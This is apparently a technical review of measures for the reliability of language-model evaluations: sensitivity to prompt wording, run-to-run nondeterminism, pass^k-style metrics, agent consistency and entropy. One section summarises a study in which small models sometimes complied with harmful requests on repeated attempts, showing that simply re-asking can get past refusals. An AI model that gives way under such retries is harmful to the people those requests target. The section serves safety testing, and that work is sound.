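Even if four wordings are equally hard overall, their measured accuracies will differ because each is estimated from a limited number of items. For an accuracy of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of four independent, normally distributed estimates averages 2.06 standard errors, or about 3.7 points. Testing more wordings increases the expected gap, which for ten wordings is 3.08 standard errors, or about 5.5 points.

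These figures assume that each wording has its own set of items. Usually all the wordings share the same items, so an easy item helps all of them, and much of the error cancels. What remains comes from items whose correctness changes. Let d be the probability that a randomly chosen item is right under one of two randomly chosen wordings and wrong under the other. If items are independent and no wording has an overall advantage, the expected spread over k wordings and n items is approximately

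cₖ × √(d / 2n), with c₄ = 2.06 and c₁₀ = 3.08.

If errors are independent at 80% accuracy, d = 0.32 and the expected spread is 3.7 points, as above. A more stable model with d = 0.10 would have an expected spread of 2.1 points, and a perfectly stable model would have none.

Some of the spreads in *SCORE* are no larger than independent errors would produce. The accuracy of Yi-1.5 34B on MATH ranged from 52.7% to 54.7% over ten instructions, a spread of 2.0 points, and independent errors on 5,000 problems would produce a spread of about 2.2. Each instruction was tested on the same problems, so the spread expected by chance is lower than that and a small real difference is possible, but the spread alone is poor evidence for one. On AGIEval, the same model had a spread of 7.6 points over nine instructions. Independent errors would explain only about 2.9 of those points, so some instructions almost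 certainly worked better than others.

### Comparing the labels of one item

Item-level measures catch the changes that cancel in an average. Let yᵢ₀ be the label that item i receives in its original wording, and mᵢ the most common label over all its wordings. Faghih and colleagues define

mismatch rate = share of items with yᵢ₀ ≠ mᵢ

right-to-wrong flip rate = P(mᵢ is wrong | yᵢ₀ is right)

wrong-to-right flip rate = P(mᵢ is right | yᵢ₀ is wrong)

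disagreement rate = share of items with at least two different labels.

They call the last of these the non-determinism rate, a confusing name because they use deterministic decoding throughout. They also report strict and any-correct accuracy.

The mismatch rate does not count items like number 5 in the example, where only one wording gives a different label and that wording is not the original. The disagreement rate counts that item, but no differently from one whose labels are evenly split. For finer detail, Faghih and colleagues also report the average share of wordings that give the most common label.

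Flip rates show the direction of change, but they can be based on very few questions. Qwen-3 14B had a wrong-to-right flip rate of 100% on MATH-500 when it reasoned at length before answering, but it had got only one of the 137 original questions wrong.

Faghih and colleagues applied these measures to 13 models on samples of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 points of the original accuracy, and never more than 7.3 points from it. The labels of individual items changed far more. Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA was the case mentioned earlier, with a mismatch rate of 23.12% even though its majority-vote accuracy equalled its original accuracy. The highest disagreement rate was 47.55%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K.

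The 23.12% mismatch includes more than changes in correctness, because answers to the two factual benchmarks could also be labeled "not attempted". Qwen-3 1.7B answered 16.9% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly. Its right-to-wrong flip rate was 33.8% and its wrong-to-right rate was 6.9%, so it lost correct answers on about 5.7% of all questions and gained them on about another 5.7%. Changes in correctness therefore account for only about half of the mismatch. In the other half, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

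This matters even more on SimpleQA, where the same model had a disagreement rate of 47.17% but answered only 2.4% of questions correctly under at least one wording. Nearly all of that disagreement came from the model attempting a question under some wordings and declining it under others. Users may well care about this, since a wrong answer can do more harm than a refusal, but it is not evidence that the model knew the answer and failed to produce it.

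GPT-4.1 was among the strongest models in the experiment. All its figures below are percentages.

| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average accuracy over wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Right-to-wrong flip rate | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
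| Wrong-to-right flip rate | 7.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Disagreement rate | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
| Strict accuracy | 25.0 | 58.5 | 70.0 | 84.6 |
| Any-correct accuracy | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |

Paraphrasing lowered the model's average accuracy on GSM8K by 4.3 points but its majority-vote accuracy by only 0.4 points. Most of its failures were on questions that it answered correctly in most wordings. Some may also come from faulty paraphrases, which especially affect strict accuracy.

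The paper's figures for mathematics are inconsistent. It gives a second value for GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on each benchmark, 87.2% on GSM8K and 88.1% on MATH-500. The higher GSM8K value can't be right if the other figures are. If GPT-4.1 answered 87.2% of items correctly in every wording, and another 6.4% correctly in at least half of the wordings, its average accuracy would be at least 90.4%, but it was 89.7%.

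The disagreement rate has a similar problem. When answers are labeled only right or wrong, it must equal any-correct accuracy minus strict accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, that difference is 26.5 points, but the paper's headline rate is 15.1%. The paper's separate rates for originally right and originally wrong questions also combine to 26.5%. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the same calculation gives 64.9%, while the headline rate is 47.55%. The headline disagreement rates may therefore be too low.

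### Scale, reasoning and models of equal accuracy

Larger models were generally more stable. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Letting the models reason at length lowered these rates to 12.5% and 3.1%. Reasoning improved both accuracy and stability on average across the four benchmarks.

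On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six model sizes, including an increase from 15.0% to 20.5% for the largest. Reasoning may help models more with calculation than with recalling obscure facts. The comparison on the factual benchmarks is imperfect, because Faghih and colleagues kept only labels on which their judging models agreed. For the largest model on TruthfulQA, this left 388 questions when it answered without reasoning and 275 when it answered with reasoning, and the missing questions may well have been the contentious ones.

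Average accuracy over the wordings tracked original accuracy closely across all the models, so a single wording is mostly enough to compare how well models do on average. Strict accuracy also rose with original accuracy, but the gap between the two was widest for models with mid-range accuracy, partly because a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong has little room to vary.

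Whether equally accurate models differ in stability seems to depend on where they are in that range. On GSM8K, six models had original accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%, and their strict accuracies were also close, from 66.9% to 70.0%. On MATH-500, Qwen-3 1.7B and Qwen-3 8B, both without reasoning, had original accuracies of 80.7% and 81.1%, but strict accuracies of 52.6% and 75.5% (69.6% and 81.1% in the paper's other set of values). This is one pair of models, chosen because it is striking and tested on about 140 problems, but it is a real case like that of models A and B, which have similar usual scores despite a large difference in stability.

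None of the models in these experiments came out in 2026. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* tested models from that year, but it disguises problems with ciphers and reversed text instead of rewording them, so its results cannot be used to estimate flip rates under ordinary paraphrase. The best models in the rewording experiment already had mismatch rates of about 3% on GSM8K, and the much higher rates of small models may not apply to current frontier systems.

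### What any-correct accuracy can show

Faghih and colleagues treat any-correct accuracy as an estimate of latent knowledge. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly, so one success suggests that it has the necessary knowledge. GPT-4.1 gave a correct answer to at least one wording for 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it had originally missed.

They then tried to recover this knowledge by asking models to paraphrase the question themselves before answering. On part of SimpleQA, the shares of correct and incorrect answers both rose for six of seven models. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% correct and 39.5% incorrect to 12.3% correct and 68.2% incorrect, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. For GPT-4.1, that accuracy rose from 44% to 45%. Much of the apparent recovery could come from models attempting more questions.

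If models had merely memorised the benchmark questions, as some suspect, they should lose correct answers when the questions are paraphrased and rarely gain any. Faghih and colleagues found that answers changed both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and they conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

### Strict accuracy depends on the number of wordings

Adding a wording can only lower strict accuracy or leave it unchanged, because each new wording is another chance to fail. Suppose a model always answers 60% of items correctly, always fails 10%, and answers the remaining 30% correctly with probability 0.9 for each wording independently. Its expected accuracy on one wording is 87%. For this same model, expected strict accuracy is 77.7% with five wordings, 70.5% with ten and 63.6% with twenty, and it approaches 60% as more are added. Any-correct accuracy and the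 disagreement rate can only rise or stay the same as wordings are added.

Strict accuracy is therefore nearly meaningless when reported without the number of wordings, and so is a comparison between experiments that used different numbers of wordings. The problem can also arise within a single experiment. One version of Faghih and colleagues' stricter paraphrase filter roughly halved the number of paraphrases per GSM8K question, which would raise strict accuracy even if all the removed paraphrases had been sound.

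There is a simple correction. If a model answered c of an item's n wordings correctly, the chance that k of them drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging this over items estimates strict accuracy at k wordings, for any k up to the smallest number available. An item with nine correct answers out of ten counts as zero at k = 10 but as 0.5 at k = 5.

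### Comparing pairs of wordings

Pairwise measures avoid this dependence on the number of wordings. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed PromptSensiScore, or PSS. For each item they take every pair of wordings, calculate the absolute difference between the two scores, and average over the pairs:

Sᵢ = Σ |Y(p) − Y(q)| / C(k, 2), with the sum over all pairs of wordings p and q

PSS = the average of Sᵢ over all items.

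The score Y is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, but it can also be a quality rating between 0 and 1, so the measure extends to open-ended tasks. With right-or-wrong labels, an item with c correct answers out of k has Sᵢ = c(k − c) / C(k, 2). In the example, items 2, 3 and 5 each have three differing pairs out of six, so each has Sᵢ = 0.5, and the PSS is 1.5/5 = 0.30. The PSS also estimates d in the noise-floor formula, so reporting it gives readers what they need to judge a spread.

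Faghih and colleagues use a similar measure, one minus the sum of the squared label shares. This is the chance that two wordings drawn with replacement receive different labels. Because the same wording can be drawn twice, the result is (k − 1)/k times the previous measure when the only labels are right and wrong. In the example it is 0.225.

PSS still depends on accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1. But with the 12 prompts they used, a model whose average accuracy is above 95% cannot reach 0.1, however its errors are distributed, while a model with 50% average accuracy can have a PSS anywhere from zero to above 0.5. The threshold therefore favours accurate models. This ceiling on PSS probably also explains some of the roughly linear relationship they found between accuracy and PSS on three easier benchmarks.

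Their other findings are harder to explain that way. They tested eight open-weight models on four benchmarks. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was stable on common-sense questions but was the most sensitive model on competition mathematics. Putting worked examples in the prompt reduced PSS for every model they tried it on, and the first example caused the biggest drop. On ARC-Challenge, a set of elementary science questions, PSS fell noticeably even though accuracy hardly improved.

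PSS compares only correctness, so it treats item 4, with its four different wrong answers, as perfectly stable. The consistency rate in *SCORE* compares the answers themselves:

consistency rate = the share of pairs of wordings that give the same answer, averaged over items.

As printed, the formula counts each pair twice, so perfect consistency would be 200%. The reported values make sense only if each pair counts once. In the example the rate is 50%, so the other 50% of pairs disagree. Item 4 accounts for the whole difference between that share and the PSS of 30%.

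The consistency rate can be low even when the spread is negligible. On MATH, Yi-1.5 34B had a spread of only 2.0 points but a consistency rate of 48.0%. Some of the disagreements were between two wrong answers, but others must have been between a right answer and a wrong one. Two correct answers always agree, so both answers were correct in at most 48.0% of pairs, while the model's mean accuracy was 53.3%. At least 5.3% of pairs must therefore have been right under the first wording and wrong under the second, and at least another 5.3% the reverse, so PSS was at least 0.106.

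Nalbandyan and colleagues also ran a single fixed instruction with five random seeds, and Yi-1.5 34B again had a consistency rate of 48.0%. On these problems, changing the instruction changed the model's answers about as much as changing the seed did.

More accurate models tended to have higher consistency rates, but there were exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate than Llama-3 70B, yet their consistency rates were within about a point of each other. Comparing consistency rates between benchmarks is less reliable because the chance of matching answers depends on the answer format. If a model guesses evenly among five options, two of its answers will match 20% of the time. With ten options they will match 10% of the time, and with free-form numbers almost never. This may partly explain why every model's consistency rate was higher on AGIEval than on MMLU-Pro.

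### Measures that use the model's probabilities

A model can give the same answer under two wordings and be much less sure of it under one of them. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, count this as sensitivity too. They collect the response yⱼ that a model gives to each wording xⱼ, then check how likely the same response would have been under every other wording. For N wordings of one item, the index is

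ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|,

where Lⱼ is the length of the response in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. POSIX is the average of ψ over all items. Suppose a model answers "yes", a single token, to two wordings of a question, with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.45 under the second. Both terms in the sum equal log 2, and ψ is about 0.69. None of the measures described so far would register any change, because the answer is the same under both wordings.

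POSIX needs no reference answers and works for responses of any length. However, it requires the probability of any response given any prompt, which many commercial services do not provide. It has no upper limit, so a value is hard to interpret on its own. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two responses can mean the same thing in different words and still have very different probabilities. POSIX then counts a change of style as sensitivity.

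The tests covered eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changing the prompt template had by far the largest effect on every model. For Llama-2-7b, the index was 1.12 for templates, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases had more effect than templates for seven of the eight models. The multiple-choice result may be partly due to the short answers. A new template can change whether the model is likely to write "A" or "(A)", and with so few tokens this would change the index a great deal even if the chosen option stayed the same.

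Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, did not reliably reduce sensitivity to wording. In Llama-2-7b, it raised the sensitivity index for paraphrased open-ended instructions from 0.25 to 0.66. Adding one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced sensitivity significantly, as in the work of Zhuo and colleagues.

For classification tasks, *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) distinguishes sensitivity from consistency. Sensitivity is how much the predicted class probabilities for one sample change from one prompt to another. Consistency is how similarly the model treats samples of the same class, so it is low for a sample that the model treats differently from the others. In one illustration, three texts all belong to the class "Person". The model classifies two of them correctly under every prompt, but its predictions for the third change from prompt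 to prompt. The third text has high sensitivity and low consistency, which together mark it as hard to classify.

Measuring sensitivity in this sense doesn't require correct answers, but measuring consistency requires class labels to show which samples belong together. If a model puts one "Person" text in the same wrong class however the prompt is worded, its sensitivity is low, but the text will stand out from the rest of its class. If the model makes the same mistake with the entire class, neither measure will reveal it. *What Did I Do Wrong?* recommends using both measures mainly for debugging, to find the samples an engineer should look at when revising a prompt.

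### From robustness to a bound on vulnerability

Someone who expects an adversary may want to know how often a small change to the input could produce a harmful output. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves an upper limit for systems whose decision is a fixed function of the input. Let h(x) be the decision on input x, and let B(x) be the set of all inputs within a chosen distance of x. Classification robustness, R, is the share of inputs for which the decision is the same everywhere in B(x):

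R = E[1 − max over x′ in B(x) of 1{h(x) ≠ h(x′)}],

where E is the average over inputs and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Vulnerability, V, is the probability that an attack on a randomly chosen input leads to an output from a specified set of bad ones. The result is

V ≤ 1 − R.

It requires that the system never produce a bad output on an unaltered input, and that every attack keep the altered input inside B(x). It also requires that a successful attack change the decision, but this follows from the first requirement when V counts bad outputs. If an attack succeeds, the decision has changed somewhere in B(x), so x does not contribute to R. Successful attacks therefore cannot be more common than inputs with an unstable decision.

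If unaltered inputs already lead to bad outputs with probability β, the limit weakens to V ≤ β + 1 − R. This version applies to benchmarks, where models get some of the original questions wrong. For example, suppose a wrong answer counts as a bad output and the paraphrases of Faghih and colleagues are treated as all of B(x). GPT-4.1 got 6.0% of the original GSM8K questions wrong, and 26.5% of questions had both right and wrong answers, so V is at most 32.5%. An adversary who always found a failing paraphrase where one existed would succeed on 30.0% of questions, which is one minus strict accuracy. A paraphrase chosen at random would fail about 10% of the time. The limit is correct here but adds nothing to strict accuracy, which gives the worst case exactly.

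The limit is a guarantee only if R covers every input in B(x). Testing eight or nine wordings out of a vast number can miss one that changes the decision, so the estimate of R will tend to be too high and the resulting limit on V too low. Maloyan also excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the input, and jailbreaks, which try to bypass a model's restrictions. These attacks change the input too much to stay inside B(x), and for them the thesis offers only a curve that has to be fitted to data.

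## Measuring variation across repeated runs of the same input

The test of Yi-1.5 34B with different random seeds showed that some of the variation described in the previous section would have appeared without any rewording. Running a model several times on the same wording measures this part separately.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

Most run-to-run variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T. If zᵢ is the score of token i, then

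probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T).

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1 have probabilities 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.25. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is the deterministic decoding described earlier.

Language models often produce different texts from the same input even at temperature zero, where in theory the output should be the same every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluations, judging models and regression tests all rely on identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 1,000 responses to the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 at temperature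 zero. There were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match at most 8% of the time. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Two differently worded outputs can both be correct, so counting distinct texts can greatly overstate how often the answer changes. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter.

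Variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 on a computer, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. The lab concluded that the variation can't come mainly from the processor's many cores finishing at unpredictable times and therefore adding numbers in an unpredictable order, although this is a common explanation.

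The order of addition changes because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. How busy the service is therefore affects the rounding in each user's request. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the text then continues differently from that point. With code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. An evaluator who sends one request at a time to an idle server may see no variation, while users of the same model on a busy server do.

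Small numerical differences between runs are most likely to change the output when the top tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary across processors, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It was also similar in size across models. If one model's benchmark results vary more than another's, the likelier reasons are that its top tokens more often have similar probabilities or that it writes longer responses, which give small differences more opportunities to change a token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer.

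The effect on benchmark scores is less clear. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero fluctuated by double-digit percentages between runs. That is more than we would usually expect if answers changed independently. If two runs disagree about the correctness of 10% of items, for example, the formula in the previous section gives an expected spread of about 4.4 points across ten runs on 250 items. A double-digit spread suggests a small test, very unstable answers, or something that affected many answers in the same run.

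Removing the variation slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a random seed for each request, which makes runs at higher temperatures repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that these runs need both a seed, to control the random draw, and batch-independent arithmetic, to control the rounding.

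Repeatable runs make experiments easier to reproduce, but they don't make the model more dependable. A small change in wording can still change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

### Counting successes over several runs

Suppose a model succeeds in c of n runs of one item, and we draw k of those runs at random. With C(n, k) again standing for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the usual measures are

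pass@k = the chance that at least one run succeeds = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = the chance that all k runs succeed = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

G-Pass@k = the chance that at least a share τ of the runs succeed = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k),

where the sum in the last formula runs from j = τk, rounded up, to j = k. The score for a benchmark is the average over its items. The formula for pass^k is the one given earlier for strict accuracy over k wordings, with runs in place of wordings.

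For an item with 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, there are 210 ways to draw four runs.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 1 − 0 / 210 | 1.00 |
| G-Pass@4, τ = 75% | (112 + 70) / 210 | 0.87 |
| pass^4 | 70 / 210 | 0.33 |

Only two of these ten runs failed, so any four of them include at least one success. Of the 210 possible sets of four runs, 70 contain four successes and 112 contain exactly three.

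Estimating pass^4 by raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, here 0.8⁴ or 0.41, gives values that are too high on average. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, so that its true chance of two successes in a row is 0.25. If we run it twice, we see two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and none a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed success rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, which averages 0.375. The counting formula gives 1, 0 and 0, which averages the correct 0.25.

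The right measure depends on what happens to the k attempts. If a programmer has tests that pick out a working program, one success is enough and pass@k is appropriate. A company whose agent handles refunds needs every run to succeed, so pass^k is closer to its concern. (Some composite scores instead subtract a penalty for variation between runs.)

As k grows, pass^k approaches 0 for any item the model sometimes fails, while G-Pass@k approaches 1 for items whose success rate is above τ and 0 for items whose rate is below it. For large k, G-Pass@k is roughly the share of items that the model gets right at least τ of the time, which makes it easier to interpret than pass^k.

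The choice between pass^k and G-Pass@k can reverse a ranking. Models A and B from the first section show this if B's success varies by run instead of by wording. Model A, which always solves the same 80% of items, scores 80% on both pass^4 and G-Pass@4. Model B, which has an 80% chance on every item, scores 41% on pass^4 but 82% on G-Pass@4 with τ at 75%. At that threshold, its G-Pass@k score approaches 100% as k grows.

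Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced G-Pass@k in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* to measure both a model's potential and its stability. They tested it on existing benchmarks and their own new ones, and concluded that models had considerable room to improve.

### Does a model refuse every time?

A user whose harmful request is refused can ask again, so a safety test should check whether any run complies. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the flip rate, defined here as the percentage of requests whose label differed among the five runs at one temperature.

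| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Larsen's headline range of 18–28% is higher because it pools all 20 runs of each request. Pooling mixes the effect of the seed with that of temperature and gives more chances for a label to differ. Many of the flips are between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average pooled flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

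The judge contributed some of the flips at temperature zero. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1, labelled the five inconsistently in 9 cases. At that rate, across all 876 requests, the judge could account for about 51 of the model's 81 flips. This extrapolation is rough, because responses that vary may be easier or harder to judge than identical ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labelled identical responses inconsistently for only 1 request in 643.

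Instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The models may have had less clear training about copyright.

A single run is often enough to find a model's usual response. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single run is one of the five.

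A model's usual response matters less if a user keeps repeating the request. Of the 3,504 request-model pairs, 454 had at least one compliant response, and for half of those Larsen estimated that a user would need two attempts or fewer on average. If a model complies 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one compliant response. Larsen did not test larger models, so these rates should not be applied to frontier systems.

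### Agents

An agent takes many actions in one run, and two runs can diverge at any of them. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't undo, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without one. Two runs can also reach the same result by different paths, which may matter even when both succeed. Suppose a customer-service agent checks a customer's identity before issuing a refund on one run, but after issuing it on another. Both runs refund the right customer, but the second would also have refunded an impostor.

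Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton also measure differences between repeated runs of the same input. Their twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions of reliability, range from 0 to 1, and higher values are better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Action types | similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
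| | Action order | 1 − (edits that turn one sequence of actions into the other / length of the longer sequence) |
| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with simulated tool failures / normal accuracy |
| | Environment | accuracy with altered data formats and tool interfaces / normal accuracy |
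| | Prompt | accuracy with paraphrased instructions / normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity, among tasks with a violation |

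In the refund example, the two runs score 1 for action types because they contain the same actions. They score 0.5 for action order because turning one sequence of four actions into the other takes two edits. The robustness ratios have a maximum of 1. An overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

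The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. In separate tests, GPT-4o paraphrased the instructions, the researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and the agents rated their own confidence after finishing.

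Accuracy improved faster than reliability over the 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and less on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same types of action across runs but in a different order, and their resource use varied widely on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well but differed much more in how well they handled paraphrased instructions. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, but on GAIA their ability to identify which tasks they had failed stayed the same or got worse.

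Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. The outcome metric may also be part of the reason. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency score of at least (2a − 1)², so an agent that succeeds 20% of the time can't score below 0.36, while one that succeeds half the time can score zero. An agent that improves from 20% to 50% may therefore score lower simply because it fails less regularly. This could also weaken the measured trend on hard benchmarks, even though the metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy.

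Temperature is another possible confounder. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but the reasoning models did not offer that setting and ran with their providers' defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so some of their inconsistency may come from random sampling that the older models did not have. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, too few to separate models with similar scores. The prompt metric, like spread, misses gains and losses that cancel out.

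A range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency appears in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of an earlier version of their work, which covered 14 models. The researchers later corrected a mistake in how that version calculated the metric. In the summary, they also consider how their pessimism could be wrong. If reliability kept improving in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

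Another objection is that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true in the limit, but think that high-stakes autonomous work would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A stricter standard of success can also change how capable an agent appears across tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

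An agent's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, and its 50% horizon is four hours. Its odds are then even at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are a success rate of 80%, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

Both horizons measure success across tasks, not consistency on one task. Two agents can therefore have identical horizons even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails any task at random, as with models A and B.

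## Entropy, confidence and accuracy at a given level of uncertainty

Most of the measures in the last two sections describe a model over a whole benchmark and require the correct answers. Someone who asks a model a question wants to know whether to trust the reply, but usually has no correct answer to compare it with. Uncertainty measures are meant to help with this, using only the model's own outputs. A good one is high on questions the model gets wrong and low on questions it gets right.

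### Three kinds of entropy

If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K outcomes are equally likely. Token entropy, answer entropy and semantic entropy all use this formula, but with different definitions of an outcome.

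For token entropy, the outcomes are the possible next tokens. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) calculates it over the model's whole vocabulary at each step of a response and averages the results. This requires the probability of every token, which many commercial services do not provide. Token entropy also combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. If a model always gives the answer 1869 but is equally likely to begin its sentence with "It" or "The", its entropy at the first token is 0.69 nats.

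For answer entropy, an experimenter runs the model several times, extracts the final answer from each response, and uses the share of runs that gave each answer as its probability. Suppose ten runs give one answer seven times, a second twice and a third once. Then

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80 nats.

Dividing the 7–2–1 split's entropy of 0.80 by the maximum for three answers, log 3 = 1.10, gives 0.73. This division can change which of two questions looks more uncertain. A 5–5 split between two answers has a lower entropy, 0.69, but a higher value, 1.00, after division by its own maximum, log 2.

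Answer entropy works badly when answers are sentences. Five sentences with the same meaning but different wording count as five answers, so their entropy is log 5, or 1.61. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, groups the responses by meaning and then computes entropy over the groups. The five sentences form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0.

| Measure | Outcomes | What it requires |
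|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | possible next tokens | token probabilities; one response is enough |
| Answer entropy | distinct final answers | repeated samples and a way to extract the answer |
| Semantic entropy | groups of responses with one meaning | repeated samples and a way to judge sameness of meaning |

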